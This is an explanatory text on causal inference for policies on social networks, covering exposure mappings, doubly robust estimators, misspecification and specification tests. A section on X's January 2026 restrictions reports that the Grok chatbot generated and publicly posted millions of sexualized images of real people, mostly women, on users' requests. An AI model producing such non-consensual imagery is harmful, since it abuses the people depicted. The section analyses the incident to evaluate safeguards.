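Most users in the first row are professionals, and most in the second are hobbyists. A comparison that ignores account type would suggest that labels prevent 5.6 reshares per user, because the 700 users in the first row average 3.6 images and the 700 in the second average 9.1.

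We now compare professionals with professionals and hobbyists with hobbyists. Labels reduce resharing by 1 image among professionals and by 3 among hobbyists. Each group makes up half of the platform, so the average effect is −2 images. The unadjusted estimate was nearly three times as large.

Stratifying works here because account type is the only thing that differs between users with different exposures. If the professionals who label are also more careful than those who don't, then even the −1 is partly due to carefulness, and the analyst cannot tell how much.

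### The joint propensity score

With twenty traits instead of one, most strata would contain one user or none. The standard remedy is to compare users who had the same probability of treatment, whatever combination of traits produced it. Statisticians call this probability the propensity score. Forastiere and colleagues extend it to a user's own treatment and the friends' exposure together:

$$\psi(z,g;x)=\Pr(Z_i=z,\,G_i=g\mid X_i=x).$$

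They prove that if ignorability holds given all the traits, it also holds given this one number. In the example, the joint propensity score for "labels, as do most friends" is 0.6 for professionals and 0.1 for hobbyists. Weighting by the inverse of the score gives an average of 5 images for this exposure and 7 for the opposite one, so the effect is again −2.

Matching on the joint score is awkward when $G_i$ can take many values. Forastiere and colleagues therefore split the score into the probability of the user's own treatment and the probability of the friends' exposure given that treatment. If professionals label with probability 0.75, and 80% of those who label have mostly labelling friends, the joint score for labelling and having mostly labelling friends is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

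1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from a user's traits whether the user labels. Sort users into subclasses with similar predicted probabilities, and check that within each subclass those who label resemble those who don't.
2. Within each subclass, model the friends' exposure, given the user's own choice and traits. This gives each user a neighbourhood propensity score.
3. Model the outcome from the user's own treatment, the friends' exposure and the neighbourhood propensity score.
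4. Choose an exposure, such as "labels, with 80% of friends labelling". Work out every user's neighbourhood score at that exposure, predict the outcome and average the predictions over the subclass.
5. Average over the subclasses in proportion to their size. Repeat the last two steps for the comparison exposure and subtract.

The subclasses make the result depend less on the exact form of the models. But the method assumes that the analyst knows the network without error, that only direct friends matter, and that $G_i$ summarizes their treatments correctly. It also assumes ignorability, which a randomized experiment does not need to assume.

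### Outcome regression and the doubly robust combination

The analyst can also model the outcome directly, without propensity scores. They fit a function $\hat m_d(x)$ that predicts the outcome of a user with traits *x* under exposure *d*, apply it to every user, whatever exposure they actually had, and average the predictions. In the example, the function would predict 3 images for every professional and 7 for every hobbyist under "labels, as do most friends", and these predictions would average 5.

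Outcome regression gives fairly stable estimates, but it can hide a lack of data. If no hobbyist had mostly labelling friends, the regression would still produce a prediction for hobbyists by extrapolating from professionals. With a propensity model, the analyst would at least see the problem, because hobbyists' estimated probability of having mostly labelling friends would be close to zero.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

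$$\hat\mu_{DR}(d)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat m_d(X_i)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{D_i=d\}}{\hat\pi_d(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat m_d(X_i)\big)\Big].$$

As in the first view, the correction weights only the prediction errors, but the analyst now has to estimate the probabilities. $D_i$ is again the exposure user *i* had, and $\hat\pi_d(X_i)$ is the estimated joint propensity score.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either of the two models is right. Suppose the analyst has the correct probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 but wrongly predicts 6 images in both groups for everybody who labels and has mostly labelling friends. The weighted errors average −1, so the estimate is 6 − 1 = 5, the correct mean. Now suppose the analyst has the correct predictions of 3 and 7 but uses a probability of 0.35 for everyone. The errors are then zero, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate,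 which is again 5. If the analyst makes both mistakes, the estimate is 3.6, the same as with no adjustment.

Double robustness protects against errors in the models. It offers no protection against a missing trait, which usually spoils both models together.

### The auto-doubly robust method

*Auto-Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects on a Network* (Liu, Zhang and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) extends the doubly robust formula to a single connected network without assuming in advance that an exposure mapping is correct. The method sets the treatments of a user and everyone within a chosen number of steps of them in the network, and averages over everyone else's treatments as they occurred in the data. The result has a clear meaning even if influence travels further than the chosen distance.

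Comparing "everybody labels" with "nobody labels" requires a further assumption. The analyst can assume either that influence stops within the chosen distance, or that a user's outcome depends on the rest of the network only through the traits, treatments and outcomes of direct friends. The second assumption allows behaviour to spread from friend to friend across the whole network. It suits reshares that pass from person to person, but not a recommendation algorithm that shows people posts from strangers.

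The method also avoids estimating the probability of each combination of treatments separately, which could not be done with any dataset. A user with 10 friends can be in any of $2^{11}$ = 2,048 situations, depending on whether the user and each friend label. Liu and colleagues fit one logistic regression that predicts a person's treatment from their own traits, their friends' traits and their friends' treatments. With one trait, the regression has four coefficients. Under their model of the network, a formula converts these coefficients into the probability of any combination of treatments in the neighbourhood. The "auto" in the name refers to regressions of this kind, in which each person's value depends on their neighbours' values.

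Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks of 800 users. To check double robustness, they gave one of the two models only random noise as input. In a network where users had about six friends on average, the true direct effect was −0.40. When the outcome model received only noise, the new method was off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.085 for an older method that relies on the outcome model alone.

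It did much worse on the spillover effect measured against a network in which nobody is treated. In the same network, that effect was 0.62, and the estimate was too high by 0.15 on average when the outcome model was useless. In a separate check by Liu and colleagues, the 95% confidence intervals for this effect contained the true value 81% of the time with about six friends per user and only 46% with about eight. Coverage for the other effects stayed between 91% and 99%. As in the first view, the few users who are untreated along with all their friends receive very large weights. A platform can't leave this effect out, because the global treatment effect compares everyone having the policy with nobody having it.

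Liu and colleagues also applied the method to interviews with 465 people in a poor neighbourhood of Brooklyn, where a tie meant a sexual or drug-injection partnership. They estimated that having been in jail lowered a person's chance of employment by 16 percentage points, and that a person who had never been jailed was 16 points less likely to have a job if half of the others had been jailed than if none had. The older method gave only 5 points for the second effect, using the same data and adjusting for the same four traits (ethnicity, age, education and past drug use). Both methods' estimates would be wrong if, say, local employers had been closing in the parts of the network where more people went to jail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignorability may fail outside experiments, and leave methods that don't need it to future work.

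### When everyone gets the change at once

Every estimator described so far needs some users who keep the old exposure. If a platform changes its assistant for everyone at once, no such users remain. The probability of being untreated falls to zero, so positivity fails and inverse-probability weights would require dividing by zero. There are also no data on untreated users after the change with which to fit an outcome model. The analyst can only compare the platform with its own past or with other places.

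X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 are a prominent example. Grok, the chatbot of X's owner xAI, has a public account on the platform. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress or sexualize real people, mostly women. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

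*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report from the French non-profit AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 images that the Grok account had generated between 25 December and 1 January. A Google vision model found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images, and a manual check of 100 images agreed. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which interprets the drop as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

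That is probably right, since a fall this large in two weeks is hard to explain if the assistant had not changed. But the timing makes it hard to say which restriction caused the fall. The second measurement dates from the day of X's announcement and the day before, so X may have acted before announcing the change, or the limit to subscribers may have caused much of the fall. That limit also changed who was requesting pictures, because verified users accounted for 22% of generations before it and virtually all of them afterwards. Subscribers may ask for different pictures.

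A share also leaves out volume. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok in the nine days from 31 December, against 311,762 in the nine days before. If half of the images in each period had been sexualized, the share would have stayed the same while the number of sexualized images rose fourteenfold. Estimates of the share depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted sexualized images of men and children, and estimated 65%, or about 3 million.

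All these figures count images that Grok made and posted, not how many people saw or reshared them. Output and exposure can differ widely, because the median Grok reply of any kind gets 44 views and no reposts, according to *Asking Grok* (2026). If a few images received most of the views, a 90% cut in outputs could reduce views by more than 90% or by much less. The number of images still matters to the people depicted, even if few others see them.

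A before-and-after comparison also attributes to the policy everything else that changed in those two weeks, and a great deal did.

- The surge itself was new. Conger and colleagues trace it to 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns both companies, posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Such crazes often fade on their own.
- Musk warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. French authorities had opened an investigation the day before, and British and Californian ones followed. Some users may have stopped out of fear of prosecution.
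- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the first restriction.

The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own website and app. Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content privately on both, and AI Forensics confirmed this on 20 January. A user whose request was refused on X could make the image on the website or app, often in a more explicit form, and post it to X manually. Counts of the Grok account's posts would not include these images. Sexualized deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's own platform in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

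Regulators need to know how well such measures work. The European Commission was still investigating whether X had done enough about the risks from Grok when the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*).

### Comparisons with other places

Researchers can account for events that affect everyone by finding users or places that the change affected less. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) did this for another change that X made everywhere, when it stopped showing who had liked a post. The study compared accounts that people might be embarrassed to be seen liking, such as those of extremists, with less embarrassing ones, before and after the change. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend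 and that the change didn't affect the second group indirectly.

One possible comparison of this kind involves Grok. X said it would also block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where this is illegal, so the rules differed between countries. But posts on X cross borders, so people in a country with the block would still see images made elsewhere. Comparing countries would therefore miss much of the benefit, as the split test does in the running example.

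Using other websites for comparison creates the opposite problem if the banned activity moves there. Suppose harmful posts on one site fall by 100 a day and 40 of them reappear on a second site. An analyst who compares the two sites will report a fall of 140, although the total across both fell by 60.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for this kind of displacement. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down. They examined what happened next on three other sites, 4chan and two they do not name.

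The study used synthetic controls. On each site, it compared each of the sections most likely to contain deepfakes with a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections. It chose the weights so that the average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. If the match is good, the gap between the two series after the event is an estimate of the effect. The method assumes that the event did not affect the other sections and that nothing else made the two series diverge afterwards. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the study repeated the analysis for each of the other sections, as if the event had affected that section instead, and ranked the results.

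| Site and section | Average weekly gap after the event | Rank among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

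Deepfake activity rose on all three sites. On 4chan the rise was mainly in demand, as 86% of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked others to make deepfake images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity elsewhere rather than suppressing it.

The evidence for an increase is good, but the evidence that the law and the closure caused it is weaker. On Site A, the rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The study suggests that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British deadline for online platforms that month. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April and came back only three days before the vote. Image generators were also improving throughout the period, which would increase AI posts but not the other pornography in the comparison group. Users displaced from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the growth, unless that site had become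 far busier towards the end. It had gathered about 49,000 posts over seven years, roughly 130 a week, and Site A alone gained more than five times that a week.

Even so, the study shows why falling counts on one platform don't establish that there is less of the material overall. X's restrictions blocked only one of several ways to get the same kind of picture, and the same company owned the nearest alternative.

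### What a staggered rollout would have made estimable

X could have learned much more by introducing the restrictions in stages, to users in random order. On any day during the rollout, each user would have had a known chance of still being under the old rules. This would have restored positivity, making the weighting estimators of the first view usable again. News stories, investigations and the fading of the craze would have affected users under the old and new rules on the same day, so their effects would largely cancel out when the two groups were compared.

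Varying coverage across regions would also have revealed part of the spillover. In the running example, suppose that on a given day 10% of users in some randomly chosen regions have the refusal policy and 50% in others, with hardly any reshares between regions. Users without the policy see 7.7 harmful outputs a week in the first set of regions and 6.5 in the second, a difference of 1.2 for 40 percentage points of coverage, or 3 for full coverage if the response is linear. In both sets, users with the policy see 1 fewer than users without it in the same region. These two parts, neither of which a single overnight change reveals, add up to the global effect of −4. A third coverage level would give some check on linearity.

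The platform would have to record both what the assistant produced and what users saw. Even then, it would miss displacement to other sites, and reshares between regions would shrink the measured spillover.

A more serious objection is that a staggered fix knowingly leaves some people exposed to abuse for longer. For a harm this severe, even a week's delay would be hard to defend. A platform can avoid the problem by staggering the feature's launch instead. If X had first opened public image editing in a few randomly chosen regions, it could have measured how much sexualized material the feature added to people's feeds while most users could not yet make any.

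## The second view: treat exposures as summaries that may be wrong

The first view requires complete exposure labels, which nobody can write down when posts travel from friends to strangers and back. The second view uses the same labels and weighting without assuming that the labels are complete.

Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, argues that analysts use a mapping in two ways. They use it to define the effect of interest, such as the difference between having all of one's friends treated and having none treated. They also use it to assume that nothing outside the label affects the outcome. Only the first use is necessary, because an analyst can ask about the effect of a user's friends without assuming that nobody else affects the user.

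Sävje illustrates this with a policing experiment in Bogotá, where researchers picked 756 of 1,919 crime hot spots at random and doubled police patrols there. To find out whether crime moved to nearby streets, they took ordinary streets within 250 metres of a hot spot and compared those near at least one treated hot spot with those near none. Nobody believes this label is complete, because a treated hot spot 10 metres away would have to matter exactly as much as one 250 metres away, ten would have to matter no more than one, and one 260 metres away could not matter at all. Finer labels would soon number in the thousands, and most streets would have no chance of receiving most of them. But the city can still learn something from the crude comparison about whether crime moves to nearby streets.

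### The expected exposure effect

If the label is incomplete, a user can have different outcomes under the same label, depending on what happens to everyone else. Sävje averages over those outcomes:

$$\bar y_i(d)=\mathrm{E}\big[\,y_i(\mathbf{Z})\mid D_i=d\,\big].$$

The average covers every assignment that gives user *i* the label *d*, weighted by how likely the experiment was to produce it. The expected exposure effect of label *a* relative to label *b* is the average difference across users,

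$$\tau(a,b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\bar y_i(a)-\bar y_i(b)\big].$$

When the mapping is correct, there is nothing to average over, so this equals the effect from the first view. In an earlier version of the article, Sävje compared the move to one made long ago by experimenters, who had assumed that a treatment had the same effect on everybody and redefined their target as the average effect when that assumption became hard to defend.

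In the running example so far, friends made all 6 of the harmful outputs that reach a user through reshares. To see what the averaging does, suppose instead that friends made 4 of them and friends of friends made the other 2. A coin flip decides who gets the refusal policy, and the analyst labels users by their own treatment and their friends' treatment.

| Situation | Own prompts | Made by friends | Made by friends of friends | Total |
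|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the policy | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Everybody has the policy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Test: user and all friends treated | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Test: neither user nor any friend treated | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The comparison gives 4.5 − 7.5 = −3, but the global treatment effect is still −4. In both groups, half of the friends of friends have the policy, so their contribution cancels, just as the friends' contribution cancelled in the plain difference in means.

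The answer also depends on how the platform assigned the policy. Suppose it treated whole groups of connected users, so that 90% of friends of friends have the policy when all of a user's friends do, and 10% have it when none of them do. The same labels then give 4.1 − 7.9 = −3.8. Sävje makes this point about Bogotá. If the city had assigned patrols by square kilometre, streets with no treated hot spot within 250 metres would also tend to have fewer treated hot spots a little further out, and the 250-metre label would pick up some of the effect of those more distant hot spots. Readers therefore learn little from an expected exposure effect unless the design is reported with it.

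For users with 100 friends, the first view's threshold labels gave an estimate of −1.7 when comparing "at least 60% of friends treated" with "at most 40%". Under the second view, this is a valid estimate of the expected exposure effect defined by those labels, but it is still a badly biased estimate of the −4 that the platform wants to know.

### Why the errors must not move together

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased for the expected exposure effect however wrong the mapping is. Whether it is precise is another matter. Sävje defines user *i*'s specification error as the gap between the observed outcome and the average for the user's label, $\varepsilon_i = Y_i-\bar y_i(D_i)$. The first view assumes that these errors are all zero. Sävje allows them to be large but restricts how far they move together, which he measures by

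$$\bar\varepsilon_d=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{E}\big[\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\mid D_i=D_j=d\big].$$

If outcomes never exceed $k_1$ in size and no user's weight exceeds $k_2$, the variance of the estimator is at most

$$4\Big[\,\frac{2k_2k_1^2}{n}+5\,(k_1k_2)^2\sum_{d=a,b}\bar c_d+\sum_{d=a,b}\bar\varepsilon_d\Big].$$

The first term shrinks as more users join. In the second, $\bar c_d$ measures how strongly users' labels depend on each other. The platform controls the randomization, so it can calculate $\bar c_d$ in advance. The third term comes from using a wrong mapping. If this term also shrinks to zero, the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the expected exposure effect as the experiment grows.

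In the running example, a user's error depends on how many friends of friends have the policy. If each user has a different hundred friends of friends, some users see slightly more than average and others slightly less, and the errors average out. Now suppose that a few large accounts determine whether a craze for harmful pictures takes off, and that a craze doubles everything people see. The comparison gives 9 − 15 = −6 in a test with a craze and −3 in a test without one. If both are equally likely, the expected exposure effect is −4.5, but even with a billion users, a single test will give about −6 or −3.

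Sävje simulated a similar problem with vaccination. Each person had two neighbours, and the disease died out once a set share of the population was vaccinated. A fair coin flip determined whether each person got the vaccine. With the threshold at 52%, a population of 10,000 crossed it only 0.003% of the time, and the error of the Hájek estimator fell almost to zero as the population grew to 100,000. With the threshold at 50%, the population crossed it about half the time, and the error levelled off at around 0.5. In both cases one person's vaccination could in principle change everyone's outcome, but the error persisted only when the experiment was likely to land on either side of the threshold.

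Sävje acknowledges that experimenters generally can't test whether the errors are only weakly dependent. His condition also doesn't give a usable confidence interval, because dependent errors can make the estimated variance too small. A usable interval requires an assumption about where the dependence comes from.

### Approximate neighbourhood interference

Leung (2019), in *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference*, assumes that influence fades with distance in the network. Take an assignment, keep it for everyone within *s* steps of user *i*, and flip the coins again for everybody else. Call the result $\mathbf{Z}^{(i,s)}$. The largest expected change in any user's outcome is

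$$\theta_{n,s}=\max_i\ \mathrm{E}\,\big|\,y_i(\mathbf{Z})-y_i(\mathbf{Z}^{(i,s)})\,\big|.$$

Approximate neighbourhood interference holds if $\sup_n\theta_{n,s}\to0$ as *s* grows, so that sufficiently distant assignments have little effect in a network of any size. Plain neighbourhood interference is the special case in which $\theta_{n,s}$ is zero for all $s\ge1$. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* explains that Leung's labels may use only treatments within a fixed number of steps, while Sävje allows any label.

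$\theta_{n,s}$ can be small even when friends of friends have a large combined effect. If each user in the running example has 100 friends of friends who matter equally, flipping their coins again changes what the user sees by only about 0.06 outputs on average, because random changes from many sources mostly cancel. But giving all of them the policy at once changes it by a full output, which is the gap between −3 and −4. Leung's condition can therefore make the estimate of −3 precise without bringing it any closer to −4.

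Leung proves that the condition holds in two standard models of social influence. In the linear-in-means model, a user's outcome changes by a fraction $\beta$ of any change in their friends' average outcome, and $\theta_{n,s}$ shrinks at least as fast as $|\beta|^s$. In a contagion model, where people adopt a behaviour once enough of their friends have, the condition holds if so few people are open to persuasion that chains of persuasion die out.

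Fading is not enough by itself, because the number of people at each distance grows. Let $M(s)$ be the average number of users exactly *s* steps away. For consistency, Leung requires

$$\sum_{s=0}^{n} M(s)\,\tilde\theta_{n,s}=o(n),$$

which says that the sum must become negligible relative to the number of users. For friend-based labels, $\tilde\theta_{n,s}$ is 1 up to two steps and $\theta_{n,\lfloor s/2\rfloor}$ after that. The distance is halved because two users *s* steps apart can both respond to somebody midway between them.

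Suppose a network has a hundred million users, with ten times as many people at each further step, up to 8 steps, and influence falls by three quarters per step, so that $\theta_{n,s}=0.25^s$. The sum is then about 570,000. Ignoring constants, Leung's theory guarantees roughly the precision of an experiment on 175 independent users. In a network laid out like a city grid, with 4*s* people at distance *s*, the same rate of fading gives a sum of about 19, and the guaranteed precision is that of an experiment on about 5 million independent users. These guarantees are for the worst case, and a real test could be much more precise. Still, influence that fades quickly by ordinary standards may fade too slowly for a network in which everyone is a few steps from everyone else. Whether reshares meet the condition is covered in a later section.

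### The network variance estimator

Leung's fading assumption also provides a way to estimate the variance. Write user *i*'s weighted contribution to the estimate as

$$V_i=\Big(\frac{\mathbf 1\{D_i=a\}}{\pi_i(a)}-\frac{\mathbf 1\{D_i=b\}}{\pi_i(b)}\Big)Y_i ,$$

so that the effect estimate $\hat\tau$ is the average of the $V_i$. The variance estimator multiplies the deviations of every pair of users within *b* steps of each other, including each user paired with themselves:

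$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_j (V_i-\hat\tau)(V_j-\hat\tau)\,\mathbf 1\{\ell(i,j)\le b\}.$$

Here $\ell(i,j)$ is the number of steps between users $i$ and $j$, and the standard error is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$. If only friends mattered, *b* = 2 would be enough, because users more than two steps apart share no relevant treatments. If influence fades with distance, some dependence remains at every distance, so *b* has to grow as the network grows.

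A larger *b* captures more of the dependence but makes the variance estimate noisier. Leung suggests setting *b* to half the average distance between users when neighbourhoods grow exponentially with distance, and to the cube root of the average distance when they grow more slowly, but never to less than twice the radius of the label. In the network of a hundred million users, the typical distance is about 8, so *b* = 4 and each user has about 11,000 others within range. Leung's theory requires that number to be small compared with the square root of the number of users, which is 10,000, so the rule is at the limit of what the theory supports. Leung advises reporting the results for several values of *b*.

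As under the first view, the estimator tends to overstate the variance, because the data can't show how much the effect differs between users. In ordinary experiments this error can only make the intervals too wide. Here the error also includes products of the effects on nearby pairs of users, and *Adjusting auxiliary variables under approximate neighborhood interference* (2024) points out that the total can be negative, which would make the intervals too narrow. This would happen if users with large effects tended to have friends with small ones. Homophily makes the opposite more likely, but a platform should not assume it.

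Gao and Ding's correction for negative variances, mentioned under the first view, sets the negative eigenvalues of the matrix of nearby pairs to zero, as *Causal clustering* (2023) describes.

### The objection that such effects need not guide policy

Suppose the platform has estimated −3 precisely. Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, accept Sävje's mathematics and ask what anyone can do with the number. In their example, a police department wants to know how many crimes one more officer would prevent. Crime on block *i* is

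$$y_i(\mathbf z)=\alpha_i+\beta_i z_i+\sum_r\gamma_{ir}\sum_{j\in N_i^r}z_j ,$$

where $N_i^r$ is the set of blocks at distance *r*, $\beta_i$ is the effect of an officer on the block itself, and $\gamma_{ir}$ is the effect of an officer on one block at distance *r*. Sending an officer to a random block changes crime in the city by $\bar\beta+\bar\gamma$ on average, where $\bar\beta$ is the average of the $\beta_i$ and

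$$\bar\gamma=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_r\gamma_{ir}\,|N_i^r| .$$

An analyst who has the wrong sets of neighbours estimates a reweighted version,

$$\breve\gamma=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_r\gamma_{ir}\,|N_i^r|\,w_{ir}.$$

Auerbach and colleagues give a formula for $w_{ir}$ that can exceed one, and conclude that the weights can be arbitrarily large. The formula appears to have an error in its indices. Under their definitions, the weight is the share of the true neighbours at distance *r* that the analyst's sets include, so it lies between 0 and 1.

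The objection still holds after the correction, because the neighbours the analyst leaves out may have effects of the opposite sign. In the running example, suppose refusals lead some people to use an outside model, whose outputs reach users through strangers. If a full rollout adds 5 such outputs a week for everyone, the global effect is −4 + 5 = +1 and the policy makes things worse. In the test, these extra outputs reach both treated and untreated neighbourhoods, so the comparison still gives −3.

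Auerbach and colleagues allow two uses for an effect based on a wrong mapping. A nonzero spillover estimate is evidence against the hypothesis that there are no spillovers, and if all spillovers have the same sign, the estimate shows which sign it is. Suppose giving the policy to more people never increases the number of harmful outputs that anyone sees. Then a fully treated neighbourhood in the test sees at least as many harmful outputs as it would after a full rollout, and a fully untreated one sees no more than it would without the policy. The expected exposure effect of −3 therefore means that the true reduction is at least 3. This bound doesn't require linearity or an assumption about how far influence travels, but the platform must rule out displacement, which the evidence on deepfake sites makes hard to do.

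In some designs, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Leung (2024), in *Causal Interpretation of Estimands Defined by Exposure Mappings*, gives an example with pairs of people. A person's own treatment raises their outcome by 1, and their partner's treatment raises it by 2. The experiment treats exactly one person in each pair, so treated people score 1 and untreated people score 2. Comparing the two groups gives −1, although treatment raises the outcome of everyone who receives it.

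Sävje's *Rejoinder* (2024), as Leung reports it, shows that the sign is always right if every assignment that gives a person label *a* leads to a higher outcome than every assignment that gives them label *b*. That result doesn't apply to the pairs, where an untreated person with a treated partner does better than a treated person with an untreated one.

Leung attributes the reversal to a wrong mapping combined with assignments that depend on each other. Assigning treatment by independent coin flips removes the problem for comparisons with a baseline that fixes the treatment of everyone in the neighbourhood, such as "untreated, with no neighbours treated". A platform can do this if it runs its own randomization. When users choose a label setting for themselves, similar friends make similar choices, so an analyst must argue either that distant influence is small or that the recorded traits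 explain why friends' choices are alike.

### Pseudo-true effects

Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, reply to the objection by starting from a policy question. They ask how the average outcome would change if the platform slightly raised the share of users with the policy, $\pi$:

$$\tau_{\text{MPE}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\frac{\partial}{\partial\pi}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{E}_\pi\big[y_i(\mathbf Z)\big].$$

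They call this the marginal policy effect and define it without an exposure mapping. In the running example, the average user sees $8-4\pi$ harmful outputs, so the marginal policy effect is −4 at any level of coverage.

Next they look for the best description of outcomes that uses only the chosen label, where "best" means the smallest average squared error. The answer is Sävje's $\bar y_i(d)$. They call this the pseudo-true model, after a term that econometricians use for the closest approximation a wrong model can provide. In the running example, at half coverage, it is

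$$\tilde y_i = 7.5 - z_i - 2s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the user's friends with the policy. Park and Yang prove that, under independent coin flips, the marginal policy effect in this model splits exactly into a direct effect and a spillover effect. Here these are −1 and −2, which gives −3 again.

So −3 is more than an arbitrary contrast between two labels. It is what the policy would achieve in the model that best fits the outcomes using friends' treatments alone. Whether that is close to the truth depends on how much the label leaves out, and Park and Yang bound the error by

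$$C\,\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_i(\mathbf Z)\mid D_i)\big]\Big\}^{1/2},$$

where *C* depends only on $\pi$. The catch is that the sum runs over all users and nothing divides it by *n*. With 100 equally important friends of friends, the leftover variance is only 0.0025 per user. Over a hundred million users it adds up to 250,000, and the bound becomes 500 outputs a week times *C*, when the actual error is 1. Park and Yang show that no better bound of this form exists, because many tiny influences that all point the same way can add up to a large effect.

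They do not claim that a wrong mapping is automatically informative about policy, and on this point they are closer to Auerbach and colleagues than the exchange might suggest. Their target also differs from the global treatment effect unless the response is linear. If harmful posts keep circulating until 80% of a user's friends have the policy, we would learn almost nothing about the effect of a full rollout from a small increase above 50% coverage. They get sharper results when influence runs through one local and one global channel, which the later section on dependence covers.

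### Testing the mapping

An obvious response is to check the mapping against the data. Tiwari and Basu (2026) propose a test for this in *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference*.

1. Regress outcomes on the label, for example on a user's own treatment and the share of treated friends. Subtract the fitted effects, which leaves an estimate of what each user would have seen with no treatment at all.
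2. Measure whether these leftovers are related to the treatments of people exactly *k* steps away. If the mapping is right, they should not be.
3. Draw a new random assignment, add the effects it would have under the fitted model back to the leftovers, and repeat the first two steps on this artificial data. Do this many times.
4. Reject the mapping if the relationship in the real data is stronger than in nearly all of the artificial data.

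In the running example, a label based on friends should fail this test at *k* = 2, because users with more treated friends of friends see fewer harmful outputs. A larger experiment makes the failure easier to detect. Suppose each user has 100 friends of friends, and the leftovers have a standard deviation of 3 outputs and are unrelated between users. The signal would then be only about 1.7 standard errors with 10,000 users and about 17 with a million.

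With *k* = 1, the test has no power against influence from two or more steps away, as Tiwari and Basu point out. No choice of *k* detects an influence that reaches everyone equally, such as a craze that starts once enough of the platform lacks the policy, because all users in the test experience the same thing. The guarantee against false alarms also requires that the coin flips are independent, that the number of friends per user stays bounded as the network grows, and that the regression comes close to the true shape of the response. If the regression doesn't, a rejection may reflect its poor fit rather than influence from someone the mapping leaves out. Tiwari and Basu describe another test, by Hoshino and Yanagi, that compares the mapping with a finer one, but the analyst has to choose the finer one.

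Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* that no test can avoid such blind spots. A test can err by rejecting a correct mapping or by accepting a wrong one. For any test, the worst-case rates of these two errors add up to at least one, so no test does better in the worst case than ignoring the data and rejecting at random. The result holds for every exposure mapping with a limited set of labels and for every sample size, even when the outcomes are bounded and the mapping is as wrong as it can be.

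A platform observes each user under only one assignment, so any data it collects could also have come from a world in which the policy affects nobody and users simply differ. To distinguish an effect from such differences, the analyst has to rule out some possibilities beforehand. Gao, Harshaw and colleagues restrict the alternative to a linear-in-means model, which lets them construct a test that reliably detects interference in large samples.

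A pass therefore shows only that the data contain no sign of the particular failure the test looks for. A rejection is more informative, but on a very large platform the test will reject nearly every simple mapping, because none is exactly right, which is already a premise of the second view. A rejection also does not show whether the estimate of −3 is off by 0.1 or by 10.

### Bounds on the error

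In *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings*, Schröder, Oprescu and colleagues (2026) have the analyst specify how wrong the mapping might be. Their method then calculates the highest and lowest average outcomes consistent with that assumption and the data. These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is valid without further assumptions.

The analyst expresses the possible error as limits on a ratio:

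$$b^-\le\frac{\Pr(\text{true label}=d\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{assumed label}=d\mid x)}\le b^+ ,$$

where *x* stands for the user's traits. For instance, suppose the analyst counts users as exposed when at least 60% of their friends are treated, but the threshold that really matters could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. For a user with 10 friends and a fair coin, the probabilities of reaching these three thresholds are 0.62 for 50%, 0.38 for 60% and 0.17 for 70%. The ratio therefore lies between 0.46 and 1.65.

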